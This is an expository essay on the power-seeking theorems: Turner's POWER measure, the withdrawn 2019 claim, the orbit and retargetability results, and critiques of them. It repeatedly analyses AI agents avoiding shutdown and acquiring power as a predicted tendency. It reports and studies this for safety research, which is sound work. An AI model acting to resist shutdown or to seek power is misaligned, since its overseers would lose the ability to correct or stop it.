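# Formal POWER and intuitive power in the power-seeking theorems

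## What POWER measures, and the first claim that was withdrawn (2019–2020)

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about whether an agent that pursues its goal perfectly would do well to gain and keep control over its surroundings, whatever that goal is. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, circulated a first version in December 2019. The best-known version is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The work centres on a quantity that Turner named POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from power in the everyday sense of control, resources, and influence over events and other people.

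In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have reason to acquire computing power and other resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued along similar lines. The thesis, now called instrumental convergence, is that some means, such as staying operational, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who has to travel as fast as possible to a randomly chosen point on Earth. That person will probably start by driving to the nearest airport, and one can predict this without knowing the destination.

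Others, including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, thought that people who expected machines to seek power were projecting a primate habit onto software. LeCun and Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial intelligence "never needed to evolve" and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate one another. Both camps relied mostly on intuition. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and analysed a particular toy model. Turner wanted a more general answer that would follow from the structure of an agent's environment and require no assumption about instincts.

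### States, goals and optimal value

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite list of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. In Pac-Man, a state is everything on the screen at one moment. The 2019 paper covers only environments in which every action has one certain outcome, so one can draw the MDP as dots joined by arrows. Some states are terminal, meaning the agent can never leave them. A terminal state can represent the end of a game or the agent's shutdown.

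A reward function assigns a number to every state, and it plays the part of the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An agent that starts in state s₀ and then passes through s₁, s₂ and so on collects

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as a reward now. When γ is close to 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and Turner calls such an agent farsighted. An optimal policy makes the sum as large as it can be. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is that largest sum, starting from s. An agent in a terminal state goes on collecting the same state's reward for ever.

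This is an idealised agent. It knows exactly where every action leads, and it never miscalculates.

### From the ability to achieve goals to a number

On the dispositional view in philosophy, power is a capacity to bring about outcomes, and a person can have this capacity without using it. Turner and colleagues adopt a version of this view in which power is the ability to achieve goals in general. This fits many ordinary judgements about power. Money helps with many projects, physical restraint hampers nearly all of them, and a switched-off agent can do nothing further for any goal.

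POWER measures how well a perfect agent could do from a given state, averaged over a large collection of reward functions. Turner and colleagues also give a more practical reason to use this average. If an agent occasionally receives a new task, drawn at random from a known collection, and has as much free time as it needs between tasks, then its best strategy is to go to the state with the highest average optimal value and wait there.

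The raw average is awkward to use, because it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and because it includes the reward of the state in which the agent already stands. The final definition deals with both:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent can't control because it is already there. (The 2019 paper subtracts the mean reward instead, which is equivalent when every state's reward has the same mean.) The remaining rewards start at the next step and have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives a weighted average of reward per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

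Suppose that rewards are IID, meaning that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that this distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n such rewards is n/(n + 1) on average.

In a terminal state the agent has no choice, so its future is worth one random draw, and POWER is the average draw, 1/2. If the agent can move to either of two terminal states, it picks the better one for each goal, so POWER is the average of the better of two draws, 2/3. Neither value depends on γ.

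The third case lies between these. Let the agent step to either of two neighbours, but make it come back after each visit. Its rewards after the start then alternate between the better neighbour, worth 2/3 on average, and the home state, worth 1/2. Weighted by the discount rate, this gives

POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which is about 0.61 at γ = 0.5. For an agent that cares only about the next step the figure is close to 2/3, and for a very farsighted one it falls towards 7/12, because the agent is free to choose only every other step.

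According to the introduction to the 2019 paper, an agent in a shutdown state "has no power", yet its POWER is 1/2. The minimum POWER is the mean reward, because an agent with no choices still receives that much on average. The absolute figure therefore means little, and the theory is mainly used to compare states. Turner accordingly defines power-seeking by comparison too, so that one action seeks more POWER than another if the agent can expect higher POWER after taking it. The definition does not refer to the agent's desires or intentions.

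The comparison can change with the agent's patience. Suppose one state leads to a choice among three terminal states after one step of waiting, while another offers an immediate choice between two. The first has POWER 1/2 + γ/4 and the second has 2/3, so the first has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3.

Turner and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments with IID reward, a state's POWER is at least as high as that of any state it can reach, in the limit as γ goes to 1. A farsighted agent in such an environment can therefore keep or lose POWER by moving, but never gain it. For example, a penniless agent with a sure route to a fortune already has at least as much POWER as it would have with the fortune. In this limit, "seeking POWER" means avoiding moves that close off future options, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of power-seeking.

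### What the average leaves to the modeller

POWER averages over a collection of goals that someone has to choose. The 2019 theorems assume IID reward because, according to Turner and colleagues, they could not prove much of interest without that assumption. A suitably tailored reward distribution could make any part of an environment appear to attract agents. The difficulty also arises in the more abstract framework of Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which concludes that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

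Using *optimal* value is also a choice, and it sometimes gives strange results. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues discuss the problem in an appendix, using an environment where the agent can go left or right. On the left, it can easily reach either of two terminal states. On the right, there are an astronomical number of actions. One leads to a third terminal state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. With uniform reward, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it can reach two terminal states on the left and only one on the right.

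Their repair is a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about. Under this variant, the left side has more POWER until the agent learns more. I think this is closer to the everyday notion of power, since ignorance makes people less powerful. But the main definition and the 2019 claims use the optimal policy.

Turner and colleagues also compared POWER with a rival measure, *empowerment*, which a 2014 overview by Christoph Salge and colleagues defines as the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about the state n steps later. When every action has a certain outcome, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. The analyst must choose n, and in some small environments the result alternates depending on whether n is even or odd. Empowerment can also miss a difference in control. Turner and colleagues construct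 two environments that have equal empowerment for every n, even though the agent can determine an intermediate state and a final state independently in the first but only one of the two in the second. POWER is higher in the first environment, as it should be.

### The claim of December 2019

To predict what agents will do, Turner needed a second quantity in addition to POWER, the share of goals for which a given action is optimal. If going left is optimal for 90% of the reward functions in the collection, an agent with a goal drawn at random from it will very probably go left. The 2019 work uses this share to make instrumental convergence precise.

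An early draft linked the two quantities by dividing the POWER of the agent's starting state among the paths that are best for at least one goal. Each path contributes the share of goals for which it is best, multiplied by the average reward it yields for those goals. With uniform reward, if the paths through one neighbouring state contribute 100 times as much POWER as the paths through another, an optimal agent is at least 50 times as likely to go through the first state. Turner and colleagues concluded from this that "optimal farsighted agents will usually acquire resources" and will generally act to avoid deactivation. Turner's accompanying post stated without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power.

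Rohin Shah, who later became a co-author, and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the theorem does not support predicting that most agents will head for the state with the most POWER, although it was natural to read it that way. Before the end of the month, Turner published a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*.

In the theorem, "contribute" refers to a neighbouring state's contribution to the POWER of the starting point, which is a different number from the neighbour's own POWER. One factor in that contribution is the share of goals for which the paths are best, which is what the theorem was supposed to predict. The other factor, the average reward, lies between 1/2 and 1 when reward is uniform. The two sides of the inequality can therefore differ by a factor of two at most, and calculating the left side requires first knowing the right. The proof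 was sound but did not support the interpretation, and Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological".

Shah illustrated the problem with an example in which the state with more POWER is chosen less often. A school-leaver can go to college and then enter one of two careers, or go to trade school and enter a third. College is still available after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open, while college leaves only two. Trade school therefore has more POWER. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, the best career is one of the two college careers two-thirds of the time, and a school-leaver who wants one of those goes straight to college.

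In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues compare two actions under uniform IID reward as the discount factor approaches 1. The first action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the second to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first is optimal for only 1/3 of goals.

A small graph reproduces these numbers. The agent can move either to state A, where it can stay forever, or to state B, which leads to two terminal states. A also has an arrow to B. The agent can therefore end up in any of three states from A, but only two from B. The best of three draws averages 3/4, and the best of two averages 2/3. A is the best final state for a third of goals, and the agent goes to A under those. Under the other two-thirds, the best final state lies beyond B, so the agent goes straight to B because stopping at A would only delay it.

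POWER measures how well an agent could do on average *once it is in a state*, but the agent's choice depends on where it is now and which route suits its own goal. The 2019 work gives the example of an agent about to be "airdropped" into an environment, with its goal still to be drawn at random. That agent should ask to land in the state with the highest POWER. An agent that starts somewhere else and already has its goal may have no reason to go near that state.

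The other gap is that POWER averages how much reward the agent can obtain across goals, while the share of optimal goals counts only which action is best for each goal, regardless of margin. Turner later found a counterexample that depends on this difference and involves no detour. One road from a crossroads leads to a dead end. The other passes through two states and then offers a choice between two final ones, so any reasonable notion of power should favour it. But if rewards are IID and tend towards the top of the scale, and the agent is fairly short-sighted, the dead end is optimal for more than half of goals. Its value depends on a single draw, which is usually above the mean in such a distribution, while the longer road's value combines several draws and stays closer to the mean. The longer road can still have the higher average because the dead end falls short by a larger margin when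 it is the worse choice.

### What Turner withdrew and what survived

Turner withdrew the general claim that agents seek out the future states with the most power or resources, and softened the wording of the original post. Turner kept the definition of POWER and the proofs, and knew of no errors in the proofs. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* still predicts that most optimal agents stay alive in Pac-Man and that most postpone the end of a game of Tic-Tac-Toe, but now only in the limit of farsightedness.

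Those predictions come from counting terminal states, without using the POWER of any particular destination. With IID reward, every terminal state has the same chance of being the best one. If all paths end in terminal states, a very farsighted agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so the share of goals that lead it into a given group of terminal states equals that group's share of all terminal states. The rule works in the college example, where two of the three careers come after college.

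Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which the agent can remain in any of eleven states, one of which is a trap. The optimal farsighted policy avoids the trap for 10/11 of reward functions, and adding more terminal states pushes the fraction closer to 1. If the trap represents shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for 10/11 of goals, even when it takes a long and complicated series of steps. The fraction depends heavily on the choice to model shutdown as one state among eleven and to give every state the same reward distribution.

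In December 2019 Turner still thought there was a good chance of proving a repaired claim in full generality, roughly that an agent tends to move towards whatever gives it more control *from where it starts*. A year later, the counterexamples had shown that no such unconditional theorem exists. Turner then looked for conditions under which the tendency does hold, and the 2021 paper stated such conditions in terms of the environment's symmetries.

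## What the 2021 theorems prove, and the dispute over whether POWER is power

According to *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a post in Turner's series on this work, the early theorems covered infinitely farsighted optimal policies in finite deterministic environments with IID reward. The IID condition is especially restrictive because it makes each state's reward independent of the others, whereas an agent that wants money assigns high reward to every state in which it is rich. The NeurIPS 2021 version of the paper drops the IID assumption and allows actions with uncertain outcomes.

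Without IID reward, though, any state can have maximal POWER. Turner and colleagues give the example of a distribution that consists of a single reward function, which assigns 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to every other state. Under that distribution, no state has more POWER than shutdown. They therefore compare two states under a family of related distributions, rather than just one, and count how often each state has more POWER.

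### Swapping rewards between states

Suppose a very farsighted agent can end up in one of three terminal states (shutdown, A or B), whose rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six possible orders.

| Shutdown | A | B | Best final state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

Shutdown is best in two of the six rows. Even without listing them all, we can see that it can't be best in more than half. Take any row in which shutdown is best and swap the rewards of shutdown and A. A is best in the new row, and different starting rows always produce different new rows, so at least as many rows favour A as favour shutdown. Swapping shutdown with B gives another two rows, in which B is best. The argument doesn't depend on the numbers 3, 2 and 1, so it works for every reward function.

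A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that such swaps can produce from it. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in *every* orbit, it is true for at least as many members as the opposite claim is. Members for which neither claim is true, because the two sides tie, aren't counted. Turner and colleagues compare this count to a vote among the orbit's members.

This is a weak sense of "most", since an even split satisfies it. Several of the theorems add that the reverse claim does not hold for most reward functions, but by the definition this guarantees a strict majority in at least one orbit, not in all. For instance, if every state has the same reward, the orbit has one member and every policy is optimal.

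A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which is the set of distributions produced by swapping the states' roles. If reward is IID across states, swapping them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has one member and the claim about "most" of the orbit becomes an ordinary inequality.

The comparisons are also pairwise. If state X has less POWER than Y under most members of an orbit, and Y has less than Z under most members, the full order of X, Y and Z may still not hold under most members, because the two majorities may consist of different members.

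### What the theorems require

Each policy produces a pattern of visits, meaning the discounted time the agent spends in each state. In the theorems, a state's options are the patterns available from it. Some patterns never matter. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two neighbouring states never needs to alternate between them, because staying in the better one is at least as good.

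Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states makes every pattern that matters from the first state available from the second. Then the second state has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every discount rate. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can stay in the first state or go back and forth between it and a neighbour where it can't stay. From the second state, elsewhere in the same environment, the agent has equivalents of both options and can also stay at the neighbour. The second state's options therefore include a copy of the first's, so the proposition applies.

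The match must be exact, including its timing. For example, a state with ten terminal states two steps away does not contain a copy of a state with three terminal states one step away. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries this result needs "hard-to-satisfy".

Proposition 6.9 extends the idea to actions. Suppose everything the agent could do after action *a*′ has a copy among the things it could do after action *a*. If the agent cannot return to its present state after taking *a*′, then *a* leads to at least as much expected POWER as *a*′ for most distributions. The claim about behaviour needs a different condition. If the agent can reach the states beyond *a* and *a*′ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) in its present state, then *a* is optimal at least as often as *a*′ for most distributions. Both claims hold at every discount rate. The paper applies this to a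 robot in a room with a vase. A robot that has not yet broken the vase can still break it later, so optimal policies should tend not to break it *immediately*, though most of them may still break it eventually.

The remaining results have looser requirements, but they apply to agents that maximise average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such an agent cares only about the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. Theorem 6.13 concerns two sets of long-run outcomes, the larger of which contains a copy of the smaller. If these outcomes share no states with any other outcome that could be uniquely best, then for most reward functions an outcome in the larger set is optimal at least as often as one in the smaller set. A building with three similar rooms fits the theorem well, because anything the agent could do for ever in one room has a counterpart in each of the others.

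Corollary 6.14, the result that bears on shutdown, concerns any state in which the agent can remain forever. If the agent can be sure of reaching at least one other such state, then for most reward functions it is optimal to end up somewhere other than the first state. A third such state makes the claim strict. The table above shows the smallest strict case.

The corollary restricts where an agent ends up, but not which states it passes through. For example, a robot can idle forever in the middle of a room. The corollary implies that under most average-reward goals the robot will not stay on that particular spot, though it may well cross it. Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave it. An agent can end up elsewhere only if it never enters shutdown, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. For the same reason, most reward functions over the states of Pac-Man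 make it optimal not to walk straight into a ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

Knowing the best long-run outcome does not always determine the best first action, because the route with more POWER can be a detour, as in Shah's college example. Turner and colleagues therefore recommend looking for forks, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. At a fork, the action leading to the larger set tends both to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. They think forks are common wherever actions are irreversible.

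### The limits that the paper states

All of this holds for optimal policies in finite environments where the agent sees the whole state. Turner and colleagues write that most real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Strictly, the shutdown result also applies only at a discount rate of γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is slightly lower. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimal behaviour to future work.

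Another difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that irregular randomness can break the exact similarity that theorem 6.13 needs. Ofer, a LessWrong user who spent more than 40 hours on successive versions of the paper, gave the example of a Pac-Man game in which one ghost moves at random and the game-over screen shows where every ghost is. A player who walks into a ghost now can be certain of reaching a particular final screen, but a player who survives the next move can't. The outcomes of surviving therefore contain no exact copy of the outcome of dying, and the corollary does not apply. These theorems don't show that surviving is optimal for most goals in this version of the game, though it may well be.

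The theorems give each member of an orbit equal weight, which is their most important limit for predictions about AI. In the table, each of the six orders counts once, but a designer who wanted the agent to accept shutdown would not pick among them at random. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others in practice, and later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify a member that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people specify goals, and counting orbit members provides no evidence for it.

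Assuming optimality also affects the measure itself, so the paper's appendix addresses the lottery problem with a repaired POWER, based on the best policy the agent knows. In the environment with five terminal states and two rare actions, the agent at first acts at random whatever its goal. With uniform IID reward and γ = 1, the repaired POWER of its starting point is then 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once the agent can reach three of the terminal states at will. If it could reach all five, the repaired POWER would be 5/6, the same as the ordinary POWER.

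So an agent can gain this kind of POWER by learning, without moving, which fits the common idea that knowledge is power. But the propositions above are about ordinary POWER, which can rank the same states differently.

### Tuition and time preference

In a 2021 LessWrong discussion, Ofer argued that POWER is a different concept from the power or influence people have in mind when they worry about AI. POWER can fall when someone pays college tuition or gets a vaccine, because they lose the option of not doing so. But nobody would call them less powerful than before, assuming the choice was wise.

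Turner answered that whether going to college reduces a student's POWER depends on the student's time preference. A very farsighted student who gives up a small share of possible careers by going to college loses POWER, but a less patient student may gain it, because college makes many careers quicker to reach.

Suppose an undecided student can either take a job for life now or enrol and, one step later, choose among nine careers for life, with each state's reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After enrolling, the student's POWER is the average of the best of nine draws, 0.90, at any discount rate γ. Before enrolling, it is about 0.76 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.91 as γ approaches 1. Enrolling therefore raises the student's POWER considerably at γ = 0.5 but lowers it slightly when γ is close to 1.

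Turner's reply is correct for impatient agents, but it doesn't apply to the farsighted agents that the shutdown results cover. When reward is IID and outcomes are deterministic, those agents' POWER never rises, even when they earn a degree.

### What counts as a different state

Ofer's other objection was that POWER depends on how finely the modeller describes states. If the student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog's contents in the state, then no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. If the student also always has the same number of actions, the possible futures form a regular tree, and with IID reward every state that the student can reach at a given step has the same POWER.

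For example, suppose an agent can go left or right, and then has two actions. On the left, both actions lead to the same terminal state, so POWER there is 1/2. On the right, they lead to two different terminal states, and POWER is 2/3. Now let each terminal state include a record of the action that led to it. The single terminal state on the left becomes two, each with its own independent reward, and POWER on the left rises to 2/3, even though the agent has gained no new abilities. The tendency to go right also disappears, because the right side now holds the best terminal state for half of goals instead of two-thirds.

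Turner called such models weird and said one should check whether a conclusion holds under plausible modelling choices. Turner also suggested that a real agent's states should be defined by its own learned concepts, in which case POWER should again match intuitive judgments of power. Few planners, for example, would treat two worlds as different because of an unread blog. But Turner offered the match with intuition as an expectation, and the theorems contain no rule for deriving states from an agent's concepts.

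Ofer replied that the problem arises without a contrived model. If a state specifies the position of every atom, different actions will leave different traces, so the states naturally form a tree. A finite tree is enough, and no hidden information is required.

Turner (2021) returned to the question in a separate post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, and argued that the modeller isn't free to choose the states. The engineer who builds an agent decides what it observes and which actions it can send, and these decisions, together with how the world works, fix the MDP. One can't suppose that the game-over screen in Pac-Man is secretly "5 googolplex" different states, because that is a false claim about how the engineer encoded the game.

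Adam Shimi agreed with the conclusion but replied that this moves the subjective choice to the design of the agent. An engineer could encode Pac-Man with only three states (the start, death, and living happily ever after), and survival would then no longer offer more options than death. Shimi thought that the need for agents to perform well rules out such crude encodings, while the need for simplicity rules out Ofer's blog. Turner answered that the architecture is a matter of fact, and that one should apply the theory to each encoding an engineer might use. He found it plausible that the choice makes little difference in practice, but did not claim to have shown it.

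The post settles a narrower question than the one Ofer had raised. It shows that a given agent's POWER is not subjective, but POWER may still be a poor measure of influence if the agent's encoding keeps a log.

### Whether a log should matter

In the comments on Turner's post, Ofer argued that one can add a log of past actions to any environment without changing anything else in it, and that it would be absurd if the log made instrumental convergence disappear.

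Turner accepted much of this, agreeing that with the log included, IID POWER is equal across the tree and most goals no longer favour any particular kind of action, because a goal over logged states can reward any sequence of actions. But the goals that people give to agents are much more structured. The original goals, which ignore the log, still favour avoiding shutdown exactly as before when they are carried over to the enlarged environment, though they are no longer IID over the new states.

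This rescues the prediction, but it no longer rests on counting every member of an orbit. In the fork, take a goal that ignores the log, with reward 3 for both versions of the left-hand outcome and 2 and 1 for the outcomes on the right. Its orbit now has twelve members, most of which do depend on the log. Going right is strictly better for two of them, going left is strictly better for two, and the other eight are ties. Without the log, going right was better for four members and going left for two. So the result still depends on how one describes states even without the IID assumption, because the description also determines which goals are counted. The prediction has to rest on a view about which goals are likely. Ofer proposed weighting goals by the chance of meeting an AI that pursues them, with more weight on simple ones, and Turner replied that one can compute POWER with such a distribution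 too.

Turner had a better answer on shutdown. Ofer had suggested that an ordinary security camera in the room has the same effect as the log. Turner pointed out that, unlike a camera, the imagined log keeps recording the agent's choices even after someone has blown the agent up. A destroyed agent can no longer affect which future occurs, so its branch of the tree stops dividing. If a surviving agent has two actions at each of ten steps and every sequence leads to a different final state, it has 1,024 possible endings, while a destroyed agent has one. Ofer had already granted that, in problems where an agent can lose its ability to influence its environment, POWER will generally track whether the agent keeps it.

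By the same arithmetic, a prisoner and a head of state have equal POWER if each has two possible movements at every step and each movement leaves its own trace. If the world is described in enough detail, IID POWER still distinguishes agents that can act from agents that can't, but it no longer reflects differences in wealth and influence among those that can.

Ofer and Turner disagreed partly because Ofer had been reading a public version of the paper that dealt with IID reward, while Turner was defending the broader theorems, which had not yet been released. Ofer came to think that IID POWER may match intuitive power well in some problems, including many grid worlds, and that theorems about such problems may be very useful. In a typical grid world, different routes to a square leave the agent in the same state, so the number of reachable states is a fair guide to what the agent can bring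 about. Turner continued to regard POWER as a very good proxy for intuitive power in general, after allowing for the limits of real agents.

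## Whether the theorems describe trained agents (2020–2026)

Developers train a modern AI system by gradually adjusting a neural network's weights until its behaviour scores well, rather than by computing an optimal policy. In 2020, while Turner was still extending the theorems, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told him that because of this difference, thinking about optimal policies "at all is misguided".

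### Optimal play and learned skill

Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent is produced. If a highly intelligent planner without any goals trained on a random reward function, it would probably develop such instrumental goals. A network that starts from random weights would more likely settle into mediocre behavior early in training and never learn to represent goals.

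Ngo also denied that an optimal policy is just a very skilled one. Under the optimal policy for human reproduction, babies would be born knowing enormous amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what people do. In a small environment, an optimal policy is a table listing the best action for every state, which Ngo compared to a cheat sheet. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but could still safely predict that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would not take over the world.

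Turner defended the theorems as a simplification, arguing that someone who models a cow as a sphere and then asks which features of real cows matter is better off than someone who refuses to model cows. Turner added that some training algorithms provably converge to the optimal policy, though the proofs cover only agents that store their values in a table. Ngo answered that almost none of those proofs apply to neural networks, and that some simplifications leave people understanding less than before.

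Turner's better argument did not assume that agents act optimally. One can predict that Garry Kasparov won't let an amateur checkmate him in two moves, without knowing what he will play instead. Similarly, if most goals are easier to achieve when the agent stays switched on, a reasonably intelligent agent should notice this. Ngo replied that agents act on the goals they learned in training, which may look very different from reward functions. Networks might easily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. Ngo was therefore questioning whether training produces agents that compare outcomes, as Turner's argument assumes.

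Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening had been "a serious error" that made the work much less useful. Turner still thought the theorems were informative about goals an agent represents internally and uses in planning.

### Reward as a training signal

In 2022 Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that a trained agent need not want reward. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to fine-tune language models. In the simplest of these, the network tries an action *a* in situation *s*, collects a total reward G, and then has its weights θ changed by

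Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to the action, ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest, and α is a small constant. A large G makes the network much more likely to repeat the action. G therefore scales the step, and the formula does not give the network the aim of obtaining G.

Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, which were probably about recognising and grabbing trash. If the robot later learns that the button causes reward, it still has no habit of acting to get the button pressed. Turner compared this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced creatures that mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. If the goal in a training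 maze is the only red object, an agent that wants red things does as well in training as one that wants reward.

Turner limited the argument to methods without explicit search. One critic brought up AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, whose search would converge on the true reward given enough computation. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from its learned evaluation of positions. In 2025 Turner conceded that a language model may have thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and that training could reinforce them. Whether a particular model cares about reward is therefore an empirical question.

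The 2021 theorems swap rewards between states and compare the resulting optimal policies. Training uses only the rewards of states the agent visits, which weakens any forecast based on these theorems. Suppose two reward functions agree on every state the agent visits in training and differ only elsewhere. Shutdown may be optimal under one and not the other, but with the same random choices, both produce the same updates and therefore the same network. In a large environment, much of the variation within an orbit (the set of reward functions that such swaps produce) can be of this kind and so have no effect on the trained agent.

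Turner has since said that the 2021 paper makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal "super strongly", and has added disclaimers to it. In a footnote to its successor, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli similarly admit to using the term reward function "somewhat loosely in implying that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's ...".

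### From optimality to retargetability

The 2022 paper identifies the property of optimal agents that the earlier proofs relied on. Those proofs took a goal under which the agent shuts down and swapped two rewards to get a goal under which it does something else. The same argument applies to any decision procedure whose choice changes in this way when the rewards are swapped, whether or not the procedure is optimal.

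Suppose a procedure takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and produces an outcome, possibly with some randomness. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single rearrangement turns every θ favouring A into a θ favouring B. No orbit then has more members favouring A than favouring B. If there are n such rearrangements, and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, every orbit has at least n times as many members favouring B as favouring A.

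In Turner and Tadepalli's main example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. For each way of choosing, the table shows how many of the six assignments make survival more likely than death, and how many make death more likely.

| How the agent chooses | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equal |
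| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among all three outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

All the procedures except the last are retargetable. Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible by its own utility function avoids the ghost as often as one that tries to do well.

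The fourth row describes an agent that picks a final outcome at random and brings it about. A Pac-Man player that instead presses buttons at random soon runs into a ghost. So the agent must be competent enough to reach the outcomes in the larger set, but it doesn't need to be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli call survival power-seeking because a dead agent has no options left. But their central theorem only compares the number of parameters on each side and doesn't use POWER.

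Counting rearrangements also gives a stronger bound than the 2021 theorems, which guaranteed that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of each orbit. In a toy environment from the 2021 paper, the agent can stay forever in any of four states, one of which represents shutdown. Shutdown can be swapped with each of the other three, so n = 3, and avoiding shutdown maximises average reward for at least n/(n + 1), or three-quarters, of every orbit. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million favours immediate death.

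To cover learning, they let θ be the reward function used in training and let the outcome be what the trained agent does. The agent's behaviour then only has to change in the right way when the reward does, and the agent no longer has to want the reward. This avoids part of the difficulty Turner had raised about the 2021 paper.

Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items in a temple with many rooms. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end, with a weight for each key, sword, torch and amulet. The first room contains only a key. For an agent that could reach everything and always maximised this reward, at least three times as many weightings would favour leaving the room as staying, because the key's weight can be swapped with that of any of the other three items.

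Real learning algorithms are more limited. DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, never picks up the first key. Since it never receives these rewards, changing their weights doesn't change what it learns, and DQN is not retargetable away from the first room. If an algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword, but learns to stay in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two items' weights makes it leave to get the sword. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that solved the game, can probably explore the whole level, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be more retargetable still.

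"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" (2022) speculates that better training algorithms are more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power over the world. The evidence for this is thin. The paper's argument about exploring the temple in Montezuma's Revenge is informal, and the learning algorithm it fully proves the result for makes a single choice among five actions with fixed rewards. The paper also accepts that its results don't apply to a procedure that isn't retargetable, and are less worrying if the AI is aligned with human interests. Like the 2021 theorems, its theorems give every member of an orbit equal weight, however unlikely developers are to choose it.

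### Goals that fit the training data

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, of DeepMind, offered a reason to take rearranged goals seriously even when designers choose the training reward carefully. In CoinRun, a platform game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end had led to the same behaviour in training.

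Krakovna and Kramár define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. They then put the trained agent in an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can reach only states it never visited in training. The rewards of those states had no effect on its training, so shuffling them always gives another goal in the set. The argument therefore depends on unvisited states, which undermined the forecast from the 2021 theorems.

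In this model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but can return to certain other states repeatedly. If a compatible goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these other states makes avoiding shutdown better for a sufficiently farsighted agent. If there are n such states, at least n times as many compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it.

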